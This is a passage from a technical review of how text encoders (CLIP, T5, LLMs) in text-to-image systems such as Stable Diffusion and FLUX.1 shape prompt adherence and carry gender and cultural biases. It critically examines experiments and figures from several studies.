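To measure the effect, Struppek and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing. They generated ten images per prompt with the foreign character and ten without it, using the same starting noise. A separate CLIP model scored how well each image matched a version of the prompt that names the culture, such as "a small Greek town". They tested one character each from the Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic and Korean scripts, and one they label African. The Greek character mainly affected images of buildings, while the Korean and African ones strongly affected images of people. The Cyrillic character had the weakest effect overall.

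They also tested the text encoder on its own, with a method that psychologists first developed to measure implicit associations in people. Let $A$ be a set of Latin characters and $B$ a set of Greek ones. For any word $w$, the test computes how much closer the word's embedding is to the Latin characters than to the Greek ones:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

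The effect size $d$ is the difference between the average of this score for words about Western culture and its average for words about Greek culture, divided by the standard deviation over all the words. A large positive value means each script lies closer to the words for its own culture. Struppek and colleagues ran the test on the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, and on M-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on data from a hundred languages.

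| Script | CLIP, effect size | CLIP, p-value | M-CLIP, effect size | M-CLIP, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

CLIP's associations are large and statistically significant for all five scripts. None of M-CLIP's are, and three are in the opposite direction. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained mostly on English may associate a foreign character with a foreign culture, while one trained on plenty of text in that script would be less likely to. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between text embeddings, so it doesn't show how the images would change with M-CLIP.

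Multilingual input does not make a system neutral about gender either. In the 2025 benchmark MAGBIG, the gender skew of generated images varies with the language of the prompt. This variation is hard to attribute to the encoder, because the training captions and images also differ between languages. In languages such as German and Spanish, the word for an occupation often marks gender too, so a translated prompt can specify a gender that the English prompt does not.

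Struppek and colleagues used two interventions to support their claim that the stereotypes came from the text encoder. First, they computed the difference between CLIP's vectors for Latin and foreign characters and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The images changed much as they had when the prompt contained the foreign characters. Second, they fine-tuned the encoder for 500 steps so that a prompt with a homoglyph got the same embedding as the Latin spelling. This removed nearly all of the cultural effect and hardly changed image quality (FID rose from 17.05 to 17.22).

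The fine-tuning result is only limited evidence that the stereotypes come from the text encoder. Fine-tuning gives both spellings the same embedding, so the image model has to treat them alike, regardless of where it learned what to draw for Greek letters. The association test is stronger evidence because it examines the encoder without any image model, and it shows that CLIP links scripts with cultures.

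The theory also predicts that the encoder matters for rare characters. Captions rarely contain an English sentence with one Greek letter, so the image model was trained on almost no pictures for that exact prompt. It must generalise from prompts with similar embeddings, and CLIP places this prompt closer to things associated with Greece. The image model must still learn what a Greek city looks like, which it can do only from pictures.

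The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and in an alphabet used for several African languages, led DALL-E 2 to produce Vietnamese imagery and Stable Diffusion to produce African imagery. Both systems use a CLIP text encoder, though not necessarily the same trained version, so the difference could come from either the encoders or the image data. The homoglyph effect can fade in longer prompts, and a strong explicit detail, such as a celebrity's name or a hair colour, can suppress it.

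### Neutral prompts and a masculine default

Common words are a harder test of the claim that the encoder is responsible. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) wrote prompts in sets of three that differ only in how they refer to gender. They started with captions containing "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, then substituted "woman" or "man" (or the plurals). The captions came from four public collections, to which they added 811 ChatGPT-written sentences about professions. They generated more than 230,000 images with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same starting noise within each set.

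They then checked whether the neutral prompt was closer to the feminine or the masculine one at each stage of generation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on different data. The table gives the results for one collection of 418 captions. The last two rows use DINO, an image network that was trained on images without captions, so the figures in those rows don't depend on CLIP.

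| Similarity to the neutral version | SD 1.4 | SD 2.0 | SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, feminine prompt | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Text embeddings, masculine prompt | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Images (DINO), feminine prompt | 0.543 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| Images (DINO), masculine prompt | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one in every comparison, and Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the other collections. They conclude that gender bias starts in the text embedding and persists through the rest of the process.

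The sizes of the gaps don't fit this conclusion, although the order of events does. Between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap between masculine and feminine text embeddings shrank from 0.022 to 0.002, while the gap between the images grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.036. If the text gap caused the image gap, a reduction this large should have narrowed the image gap at least somewhat. Part of the reduction is due to scale, since all of OpenCLIP's similarities are close to 1. But even as a share of the distance from 1, the masculine advantage in the text embeddings fell from about 24% to about 10%.

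The bias may also come from the training images. Girrbach and colleagues found that about 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M appear to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. If the images whose captions mention only a "person" have a similar imbalance, even a model that matched its training data perfectly would draw more men for such captions, whichever text encoder it used. The encoder may also contribute, but finding the same bias in its text embeddings doesn't show how much.

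Wu and colleagues also examined the objects in the pictures. In most of the collections, changing the gender in the prompt made no significant difference to the objects the prompt named, but in every collection it changed the objects the prompt left open. They scored each object from 0 (appeared only with feminine prompts) to 1 (appeared only with masculine prompts). With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and captions from Flickr30k, "family" scored 0.11, "salad" 0.22 and "child" 0.31, compared with 0.89 for "skateboarder" and 0.91 for "baseball team". A system can therefore draw the requested objects equally well for men and women and still add different objects because of inherited associations.

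### A theorem and a test with balanced images

Stable Diffusion's text encoder and image data have similar biases, so its outputs alone can't show which matters more. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) approached the problem with a theorem and an experiment using balanced image data.

The theorem covers encoders that nearly merge two prompts. Let $b$ be the prompt "nurse" and $a_1 + b$ the prompt "female nurse". Assume that the image model's predictions change by at most $L$ times the distance between two text embeddings, and let $T$ be the length of the denoising process. If

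$$\lVert f(b) - f(a_1 + b) \rVert \le \frac{\delta}{L\sqrt{T}}$$

then the total variation distance between the images for the two prompts is at most $\delta$. (Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.) The proof adds up the differences between the two sets of predictions over the whole denoising process, which limits how far apart the final distributions can be. A further assumption is that pictures of male and female nurses hardly overlap. It follows that if $\delta$ is small, "nurse" will produce almost only women.

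Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extremely strong requirement. The images for "nurse" and "male nurse" must be almost completely different, so by the same inequality their embeddings must be far apart. With $\delta = 0.1$, "male nurse" must be at least eight times as far from "nurse" as "female nurse" is. In Wu and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4, feminine captions are only about 1.15 times as far from the neutral ones as masculine captions are. Those captions are about people in general, and the imbalance may be greater for nurses. Still, the theorem proves only that an extremely biased encoder will produce biased images, and it doesn't show that CLIP's milder biases do.

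Kuchlous and colleagues found a mild correlation across 146 professions between the gender leaning of CLIP's text embeddings and the gender of the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. Stable Diffusion's training data were also unbalanced, so to isolate the encoder's effect, the researchers trained a small image model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures. The pictures showed 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three groups: nurses, philosophers and people in general. All the people were white with black hair, and men and women in the same group had the same clothes and background.

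The text embeddings were word vectors learned from news articles. In these vectors, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.441 with "woman" and 0.255 with "man". "Philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" is almost neutral. An ideal image model would generate equal numbers of men and women in each group despite these differences.

| Prompt | Women in the training images | Women in the generated images | Usable images |
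|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 50% | 59.6% | 109 |
| Person | 50% | 50.4% | 139 |
| Philosopher | 50% | 44.6% | 130 |

The results lean in the same direction as the word vectors, but they are based on few images. Two reviewers labelled 170 images per prompt and discarded those with no recognisable person, gender or occupation, which removed more than a third of the nurse images. The remaining samples have a margin of error of about nine points, so the gender split among nurses is only just distinguishable from an even one, and the split among philosophers isn't. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is more convincing.

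If the effect is real, it comes from the image model falling short of the optimum. The model was clearly far from optimal, since some of its pictures contained no person. The effect is also modest. The share of women changed by about ten percentage points at most, even with strongly gendered vectors and a poorly trained image model, which should both favour the encoder's influence.

This experiment is relevant to the later switch to T5 and LLMs because its word vectors were learned from text alone. Their gender associations seem to have skewed the images even though the vectors had no link to pictures of nurses. At least in a small model, an encoder can pass on a stereotype without being trained on image-text pairs as CLIP was.

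### Correcting the encoder after training

According to *LightFair* (2025), the text encoder introduces bias into Stable Diffusion and the image model then amplifies it. In CLIP's shared space for text and images, the vector for "CEO" is closer to images of male CEOs than female ones, while the vector for "nurse" is closer to images of female nurses. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between an occupation's distances to male and female images was associated with a stronger gender skew in the generated images.

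The evidence for amplification is a comparison in *LightFair* covering six occupations. For each occupation, the paper calculates the difference between two similarities, such as that of "doctor" to "male doctor" and that of "doctor" to "female doctor". This difference is larger for CLIP's embeddings of the generated images than for the text embeddings. But text-to-text and image-to-image similarities have different ranges in CLIP, so a larger difference for the images doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

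Comparing bias in the text embeddings with bias in the images can be misleading. In Wu and colleagues' data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the gap between masculine and feminine prompts is 0.022 in the text embeddings and 0.014 in CLIP's image vectors, which would mean that the image model reduces the bias. For version 2.0, the gaps are 0.002 and 0.020, which would mean that it amplifies the bias tenfold. However, the image gaps are similar in the two versions, and most of the apparent change comes from the scale of the new text encoder's embeddings. An image model may well amplify associations, since guidance alone can do so, but this measurement doesn't establish that it does.

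*LightFair*'s main contribution is a correction that trains about 3.7 million additional parameters in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and leaves the image model unchanged. Training adjusts each occupation's embedding until it is equally similar to the average image of a man and the average image of a woman in that occupation. Details such as hair and facial features appear late in denoising, so the system uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the process and the corrected one after that.

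The correction reduced an index of gender imbalance, where lower means men and women appear more equally often, from 0.73 to 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 for version 2.1. These tests used prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", with 100 images per prompt. For 30 prompts about occupations taken from a web collection, the score for version 1.5 fell less, from 0.61 to 0.48. The score hardly changed for a version of Stable Diffusion built on a diffusion transformer, from 0.33 to 0.29.

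This is good evidence that adjusting the encoder can even out the images, but much weaker evidence about where the skew came from. If CLIP had no gender associations and the image model had learned from its own training pictures that nurses are women, moving the embedding for "nurse" towards "male nurse" would still produce more men. Adding the word "male" to half of all prompts would do the same, without showing that the users' prompts had caused the skew.

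*LightFair* justifies its focus on the encoder by pointing out that the image model shows little bias when the prompt specifies a gender. But such a prompt leaves no gender for the image model to fill in, so even a model that had learned a strong gender association from its own data would show little bias if it follows the prompt.

### Measuring bias with CLIP

Several of these studies also use CLIP to measure the bias they attribute to CLIP. Struppek and colleagues scored cultural content with OpenCLIP, which they chose because its training data differed from that of the CLIP model in Stable Diffusion 1.5. *LightFair* measures distances to CLIP's image vectors, and Kuchlous and colleagues used CLIP to sort Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits into men and women. Other results don't have this problem. Several of Wu and colleagues' image measures don't use CLIP, and human reviewers labelled the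 pictures in the balanced-data experiment.

CLIP score is a poor measure of gender bias because it can be higher for stereotyped images. Kuchlous and colleagues used it to compare pictures of male and female medical professionals. For the prompt "doctor", the pictures of men scored 0.02 higher on average than those of women, but for "nurse" the same pictures scored 0.061 lower. A system that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would get an alignment score more than 5% higher than one that drew equal numbers of men and women.

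One proposed method scores each image against "male doctor" and "female doctor" separately and keeps the higher score. In its developers' tests, the result stayed roughly the same whatever the proportion of men and women. The method requires someone to list the relevant groups in advance, and it would still be unfair if CLIP matched one group's pictures to their label better than another's.

The distance between a text and an image in CLIP depends on both the text encoder and the image encoder. If "CEO" is closer to pictures of men, the image encoder may be partly responsible, although Stable Diffusion doesn't use it to read the prompt. These comparisons also normally use CLIP's pooled embedding rather than the token vectors that the image generator receives.

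These problems become more serious when developers replace CLIP. T5 and text-only LLMs have no image encoder, so researchers can't measure the distance between their vector for "CEO" and a picture of a man. Passing the generated images through CLIP to compare their embeddings with CLIP's would bring CLIP's associations back into the measurement.

Tests that compare text with text, such as the one for foreign scripts, do work on T5 and LLMs, but their raw similarities are hard to compare between encoders. Even the two CLIP encoders in Wu and colleagues' study differ so much in scale that a gap of 0.002 in one can't be compared directly with a gap of 0.022 in the other. A fair comparison of encoders has to use the generated images, labelled by the same human or automatic method for every system.

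### The case for the image data

The best evidence for the role of image data is Girrbach and colleagues' annotation of LAION-400M, in which gender counts predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion, they took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and collected the images whose captions contain each word and which show only men or only women. They then compared the share of these images showing women with the share of women in about 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for each category, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". The correlation was 0.80 for both versions they tested, 1.1 and 1.4.

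Squaring the correlation gives about 0.64, so a straight line accounts for about 64% of the variation between categories. This doesn't mean that the data cause 64% of the skew in any one category, because the correlation would be the same if Stable Diffusion drew ten percentage points too many men in every category. The other 36% can't simply be attributed to the encoder. Some of it is sampling error, since a share based on 100 images can easily be off by several points. Some may come from indirect links, for example when "sailor" often appears with another word associated with men.

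Stable Diffusion 1.4 combines two networks trained on different datasets. OpenAI trained the CLIP text encoder on its own unpublished image-caption pairs, while the image model was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M. Yet the LAION-400M counts predict Stable Diffusion's skew about as well as they predict the skew of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. For one such CLIP model, the fraction of the bias that the counts explained ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs were used to measure the bias.

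This is some evidence that the image model's own training data is a source of the stereotypes, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI's image-text pairs also came from the web and probably contain many of the same imbalances.

The study also leaves out rare categories, where the encoder should have the most influence. Girrbach and colleagues included only categories that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, because they could not measure the data reliably for rarer ones. The high correlation they found for common words is therefore compatible with Struppek and colleagues' evidence that the encoder matters for rare characters. Girrbach and colleagues' results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few categories occurred often enough with people who aren't white.

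A system can produce stereotypes without CLIP, as Imagen did when depicting professions. Saharia and colleagues also noticed that it tended to generate people with lighter skin. Imagen's image model was trained partly on LAION-400M, whose imbalances Girrbach and colleagues later measured, so the training images are one likely source of the bias. T5's training text is another, since word vectors from news articles seem to have had an effect in the experiment with balanced images.

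Without figures for a matching system that uses CLIP, it is impossible to tell whether the switch to T5 made Imagen's stereotypes weaker, stronger or just different. Struppek and colleagues expected Imagen to respond to foreign characters much as DALL-E 2 did, because Imagen was also trained on data from the web, but they could not test this while Google kept the system private.

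## 2022–2024: Combining encoders in eDiff-I, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1

In Imagen's experiments, T5 did better than CLIP on difficult prompts but showed no advantage on simple captions. From late 2022, several developers used more than one encoder. Nvidia combined CLIP and T5 in eDiff-I (2022). Stability AI used two CLIP encoders in SDXL (2023) and added T5 in Stable Diffusion 3 (2024). Black Forest Labs used T5 and a single CLIP vector in FLUX.1 (2024).

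These mixed systems allow an experiment that takes less compute than swapping encoders. If an image model has learned to work with any subset of its encoders, researchers can switch one off and compare the pictures without retraining. This is less conclusive than a swap because the image model has still learned from all the encoders together, but it shows what each encoder contributes to that system.

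### eDiff-I with CLIP, T5 or both

In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) gave a U-Net text embeddings from both T5-XXL and CLIP ViT-L/14. During training, they randomly set each encoder's whole output to zero, independently of the other. The U-Net therefore learned to work from either encoder alone and, when every input was zero, to predict without a prompt, which classifier-free guidance requires.

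With CLIP alone, the pictures usually contained the right main object but had errors in composition, counting and written text. One was missing the brown jacket and hat described in its prompt, and another was missing a green parrot. With T5 alone, the composition was better but the main object was sometimes wrong, for example a dog of the wrong breed. Pictures made with both encoders matched their prompts best.

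The wrong breed may result from how the two encoders were trained. CLIP learned breed names together with photographs, so it probably gives similar vectors to breeds that look alike. T5 learned them from text, so it may give similar vectors to breeds that come from the same country or do the same work. CLIP's vectors would then be the better guide to the appearance of a breed with few training pictures. This is conjecture based on a handful of published pictures, but it fits the theory that an encoder matters most for rare prompts.

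Balaji and colleagues also plotted FID against CLIP score over a range of guidance weights. On COCO, CLIP and T5 performed about equally well, as they had in the Imagen experiments, and using both worked much better. On Visual Genome, T5 did better than CLIP, and the combination was again best. The COCO captions average 10.62 words and the Visual Genome captions 61.92, so Balaji and colleagues conclude that T5 works better than CLIP when the text is more descriptive.

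Caption length could be another explanation. Sixty-two English words are about 80 tokens, and CLIP accepts at most 77, so it may not have processed the ends of the longer captions. On the other hand, CLIP score could favour images made from CLIP's own embeddings, which makes T5's lead on Visual Genome more convincing.

eDiff-I's best FID on COCO was 6.95 (7.04 according to another passage in the paper), compared with 7.27 for Imagen. This is weak evidence for combining encoders, because eDiff-I also used separate copies of the image model for different noise levels. Without those copies it scored 7.35, slightly worse than Imagen, which had T5 alone.

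### SDXL's second CLIP encoder

Stability AI first tried adding a larger text encoder of the same kind. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) passes each prompt through both the CLIP ViT-L encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. Both encoders split the prompt into the same tokens, so SDXL can join their outputs token by token. For each token, it joins 768 numbers from the second-to-last layer of the smaller encoder and 1,280 from that of the larger one into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, so the number of vectors in the sequence doesn't change. The image model also receives OpenCLIP's pooled embedding, whereas earlier versions of Stable Diffusion used no pooled embedding.

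SDXL's two text encoders have 817 million parameters in total, compared with 123 million for Stable Diffusion's original encoder. Both SDXL encoders are CLIP models trained with a contrastive loss, so SDXL tests the effect of adding CLIP capacity and provides no direct evidence about T5.

SDXL's results don't isolate the effect of adding a second CLIP encoder either. When users chose their favourite among images from four systems, they picked SDXL with an extra network that refines details 48.44% of the time, SDXL alone 36.93% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 less than 8% of the time each. But Podell and colleagues had also tripled the size of the U-Net to 2.6 billion parameters, retrained the network that compresses the images, and given the U-Net information about the size and cropping of each training picture. They attribute the better written text in SDXL's images to both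 the larger text encoder and the system's overall scale.

### How Stable Diffusion 3 joins three encoders

Esser and colleagues kept SDXL's two CLIP encoders and added T5-XXL. As in SDXL, they joined the two CLIP outputs token by token, which gives 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers. T5's last layer produces another 77 vectors of 4,096 numbers. Joining these to the CLIP vectors token by token would mix up words, because T5 has a different vocabulary and its fifth token may belong to a different word from CLIP's fifth token.

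Stable Diffusion 3 puts the two sequences one after the other instead. To make the vectors equally long, it first adds 2,048 zeros to the end of each CLIP vector:

$$c_{\text{tokens}} = \begin{bmatrix} c_{\text{L}} & c_{\text{bigG}} & 0 \\ & c_{\text{T5}} & \end{bmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{154 \times 4096}$$

The first 77 rows of the sequence come from CLIP and the last 77 from T5, so every word of the prompt appears at least twice. The image model's joint attention can use either version. Esser and colleagues also tried giving the CLIP and T5 tokens separate weights inside the image model, but they dropped the idea because the gain was small.

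The system separately joins the pooled embeddings from the two CLIP encoders, 768 numbers from the smaller and 1,280 from the larger, into a single vector that includes nothing from T5. It combines this vector with the signal for the noise level and uses the result to rescale and shift activations throughout the image model.

T5 needs about 19 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.5 and 2.8 for the CLIP encoders. Running it during training would have nearly doubled the time per step for a two-billion-parameter image model, so Esser and colleagues computed all the embeddings in advance. Users can't do this for new prompts, so the researchers designed the system to work without T5 as well.

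Stable Diffusion 3 was trained with each of its three text encoders' outputs independently set to zero with a probability of 46.4%. All three outputs are zero in $0.464^3$, or about 10%, of the training steps, which is the usual share for classifier-free guidance. By the same calculation, all three encoders are active in about 15% of steps, and the two CLIP encoders without T5 in about 13%. The image model was therefore trained almost as often with the CLIP pair as with the full set, so comparing the two is reasonably fair.

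### Stable Diffusion 3 without T5

For the comparison, Esser and colleagues replaced T5's vectors with zeros and asked people to choose between the resulting images and those from the full system. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a broad test collection.

| Human comparison | Share won by the version without T5 |
|---|---|
| Visual aesthetics | 50% |
| Prompt adherence | 46% |
| Written text in the image | 38% |

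T5 made no difference to how attractive the images were and only a small difference to how well they followed the prompt. Esser and colleagues saw significant gains from it only for very detailed scenes and longer written text. T5 receives 77 tokens in this design, the same number as CLIP, so its advantage on detailed prompts can't come mainly from reading more of the prompt. This supports eDiff-I's result for long captions, which CLIP's input limit might have explained.

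The result is surprisingly weak for an encoder that had beaten CLIP in all 11 categories of DrawBench in the Imagen experiments. This time the CLIP side was stronger, with two encoders instead of one, the image model was a much larger diffusion transformer, and the prompts were different. The image model may also have learned something from T5 during training that it could still use when T5 was switched off. Esser and colleagues tested only the removal of T5, so their figures don't measure how much the system would lose without CLIP.

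One plausible reason written text suffered most is spelling. A common word such as "peace" is usually a single token, which doesn't show the letters it contains, so the encoder has to have learned the spelling and pass it on in the vector. T5 is trained to restore missing text exactly, including rare words split into fragments, which somewhat rewards learning how words are spelled. CLIP only has to distinguish one caption from the others in a batch, which rarely depends on a single letter.

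Errors in written text are also easier to notice. A rater may not notice that a bird is missing from a crowded landscape, but a sign that reads "Hapy Holidays" is clearly wrong. A sign with several words also needs them in the right order, and CLIP's training does little to teach word order.

The image model must also distinguish words it should write from words it should draw. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* gives some evidence that the text encoder supplies this information. Its experiment replaced each word's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position, which removes the influence of the surrounding prompt. On DrawBench's prompts for written text, a vision-language model judged the resulting images at least as good as the normal ones in only 27% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3 and 37% for FLUX.1. The paper links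 these low figures to quotation marks, which change the vector of the word they enclose. But the experiment averaged the CLIP and T5 vectors together, so it doesn't show whether T5 marks quoted words better than CLIP does.

None of these explanations separates the effect of T5's training from the effect of its size. T5-XXL has almost six times as many parameters as the two CLIP encoders together, and Podell and colleagues had already found that a larger CLIP encoder improved the text rendered in images.

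### Gains that came from elsewhere

Esser and colleagues also collected GenEval scores for earlier systems, which allow a rough comparison of the encoders. DeepFloyd IF uses T5 without CLIP. In the column for two colours, the system must draw two objects, each in the right colour. The Stable Diffusion 3 scores are for versions at the same image resolution, before tuning towards human preferences.

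| System | Text encoders | Overall | Counting | Position | Two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | larger CLIP | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| SDXL | two CLIPs | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, smallest | two CLIPs and T5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
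| Stable Diffusion 3, largest | two CLIPs and T5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

DeepFloyd IF counted objects much better than SDXL and was better at assigning colours, which fits what eDiff-I's images suggested about T5. It was no better at positioning objects, although a language model should help with prompts like "a car on the left of a bus". These finished systems differ in many other ways, so the scores are only suggestive evidence of the text encoder's effect.

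The largest and smallest versions of Stable Diffusion 3 are a better comparison because they use the same encoders and differ mainly in the size of the image model. The largest scored 0.40 for position and the smallest 0.16, about the same as SDXL. Even if T5's vectors contain the information needed to place objects correctly, a small image model apparently can't make much use of it.

Better captions had a similar effect. Esser and colleagues trained two small models with the same three encoders, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of original captions and captions written by a vision-language model. The original captions often leave out the background and the arrangement of the scene. With the mix, the overall GenEval score rose from 0.43 to 0.50, the score for two colours from 0.12 to 0.25, and the score for position from 0.07 to 0.18. These gains are as large as many of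 the differences between systems with different encoders, so T5 should not get all the credit for the improvement from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3.

### FLUX.1 and what remains of CLIP

FLUX.1 uses less of CLIP than Stable Diffusion 3 does. It drops the larger CLIP encoder and keeps only the pooled vector from the smaller one, CLIP ViT-L/14. T5-XXL supplies all the token vectors.

| System | Source of the token vectors | Source of the pooled vector |
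|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | none |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | the same two, and T5-XXL | both CLIP encoders |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L/14 |

In FLUX.1, only 768 numbers per prompt come from CLIP, but they affect the whole image. This pooled vector is poorly suited to assigning colours to separate objects, but it could easily indicate that the image is a painting rather than a photograph, or that the person in a portrait is a woman. In eDiff-I, CLIP's text embeddings helped to determine the overall look of an image, and an optional CLIP embedding of a reference picture was enough to transfer its style. FLUX.1 may therefore have avoided most of CLIP's trouble with composition while keeping some of its associations.

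CLIP can also influence a system through the training data. Balaji and colleagues used a CLIP model to filter the training data for eDiff-I, discarding pairs whose image and caption matched too poorly. Kuchlous and colleagues found that CLIP scores pictures of men higher for "doctor" and pictures of women higher for "nurse". A strict threshold could therefore remove more pictures of male nurses than of female nurses, and the image model would learn from the remaining data. The eDiff-I paper does not show whether this happened, but if it did, replacing the text encoder would not undo it.

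### Steering FLUX.1 through its CLIP vector

In an experiment from April 2026, Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, changed the gender and ethnicity of the people in FLUX.1's images by altering only the pooled CLIP vector. They began with ten professions, including doctor, teacher and mechanic. For each attribute $A$, such as "female", they encoded prompts about these professions with and without the attribute and averaged the differences:

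$$v_A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left[E(u_k \text{ with } A) - E(u_k)\right]$$

Here $E$ is CLIP's pooled embedding and $u_k$ is the prompt for profession $k$. They scaled $v_A$ to length one and added it to the embedding $e$ of a new prompt:

$$e' = e + \alpha\, v_A$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For the prompt "A photo portrait of a nurse", the image model received T5's unaltered vectors and a CLIP vector shifted towards, for example, "male".

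Sambandham and Schön had to average the gender direction over professions. When they computed it from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the images of carpenters still showed men. Zhuang and colleagues had met the same problem with colours, because an adjective's effect on CLIP's vectors depends on the noun.

Increasing $\alpha$ gradually changed the images for all ten professions. Carpenters switched from men to women at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses switched from women to men at about 1.5. Above 3, the people no longer looked like members of the profession.

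For the main test, Sambandham and Schön fixed $\alpha$ at 1.25 and generated 100 images for each of four professions. They drew from directions they had prepared for two genders, four ethnic groups (white, Black, Asian and Indian) and the eight combinations, so that the groups should appear equally often. They then classified each image with a model trained on labelled faces. They measured diversity by entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone belongs to one group) to 1 (all groups are equally common). For two genders, a value of 0.50 means a split of about 89 to 11. They also asked three vision-language models whether the person was, for example, a nurse, and averaged the probability of "yes".

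| FLUX.1, default → steered | Gender entropy | Ethnicity entropy | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

These figures are for the combined directions, such as "Black female". By default all the nurses had the same gender, and after steering the split was about 82 to 18. With directions for gender alone, the split was about 63 to 37. Sambandham and Schön describe the four professions as unseen, but "mechanic" is also one of the ten they list for computing the directions. The other three are fairer tests, and the method worked on them too.

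They repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a later version of Stable Diffusion 3. Gender entropy for mechanics rose from 0.00 to 0.99, but for flight attendants it reached only 0.53, a split of about 88 to 12.

This is good evidence that the pooled CLIP vector can carry gender and ethnicity into the image. A system with T5 as its main encoder still responds strongly to CLIP's information about a person, at least when T5's description doesn't specify these traits.

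This doesn't show that the default skew comes from CLIP. As with *LightFair*'s correction, shifting an embedding towards "male" would produce more men whatever had caused the skew. The two encoders always received the same caption during training, so both could convey that a caption mentioned a man, and the image model could learn to respond to either. But the skew appears when neither encoder's output specifies gender, and how the model behaves then is a separate question.

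Sambandham and Schön steered CLIP because they assumed that its pooled vector holds global attributes, including demographic ones, while T5's vectors hold detailed linguistic structure. They did not steer T5 for comparison. T5 also encodes the word "male" when a prompt contains it, so shifting its vectors might work equally well.

The difference between nurses and carpenters is ambiguous in the same way. Nurses may need a stronger push because CLIP's vector for "nurse" already leans further towards women. But the push may also have to overcome T5's vectors or what the image model learned from its training images.

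DebiasVL, one of the methods that Sambandham and Schön used for comparison, is closer to removing an association than adding an attribute, because it tries to give phrases such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" the same embedding. In FLUX.1 it raised gender entropy for mechanics from 0.08 to 0.86 but left it at 0.00 for nurses. If DebiasVL did remove CLIP's gender association for "nurse", the skew must have had another source as well. But whether it did is very uncertain, because Sambandham and Schön had modified the method to steer towards particular groups, and it may simply have failed on nurses.

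A more direct test would give the image model CLIP's pooled vector for "a person" and T5's vectors for "a nurse". If the nurses were still almost all women, the skew would not depend on CLIP's vector for "nurse". Researchers could also test Stable Diffusion 3, because it was trained with every subset of its three encoders, including T5 alone in about 12% of steps by the calculation above. They could run the same prompts with T5 alone and with CLIP alone, then count the men and women in its images. A difference would show that the encoders affect the skew in that system, though the cause could still be what the image model learned to associate with each encoder's vectors.

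## 2024–2026: How large language models are connected to image models

By 2024, decoder-only LLMs had overtaken T5 on tests of language understanding, so they seemed good candidates to replace it as the text encoder. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding*, Ma, Zong and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest way to do this. They trained a diffusion transformer that attends to the last-layer vectors of Meta's LLaMA 3 8B and compared it with versions that use T5. Images followed the prompt less closely with LLaMA 3 8B than with T5-XL, and the larger T5-XXL did considerably better than T5-XL.

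### Why the LLM did worse than T5

One of the two reasons Ma and colleagues give is the training objective. An LLM learns to predict the next token, so at the word "red" in "a red car", its last layer has to produce a vector the model can use to predict "car". That vector may contain more about likely next words than about "red". T5's encoder only has to represent the passage for the decoder, which fills in the missing text.

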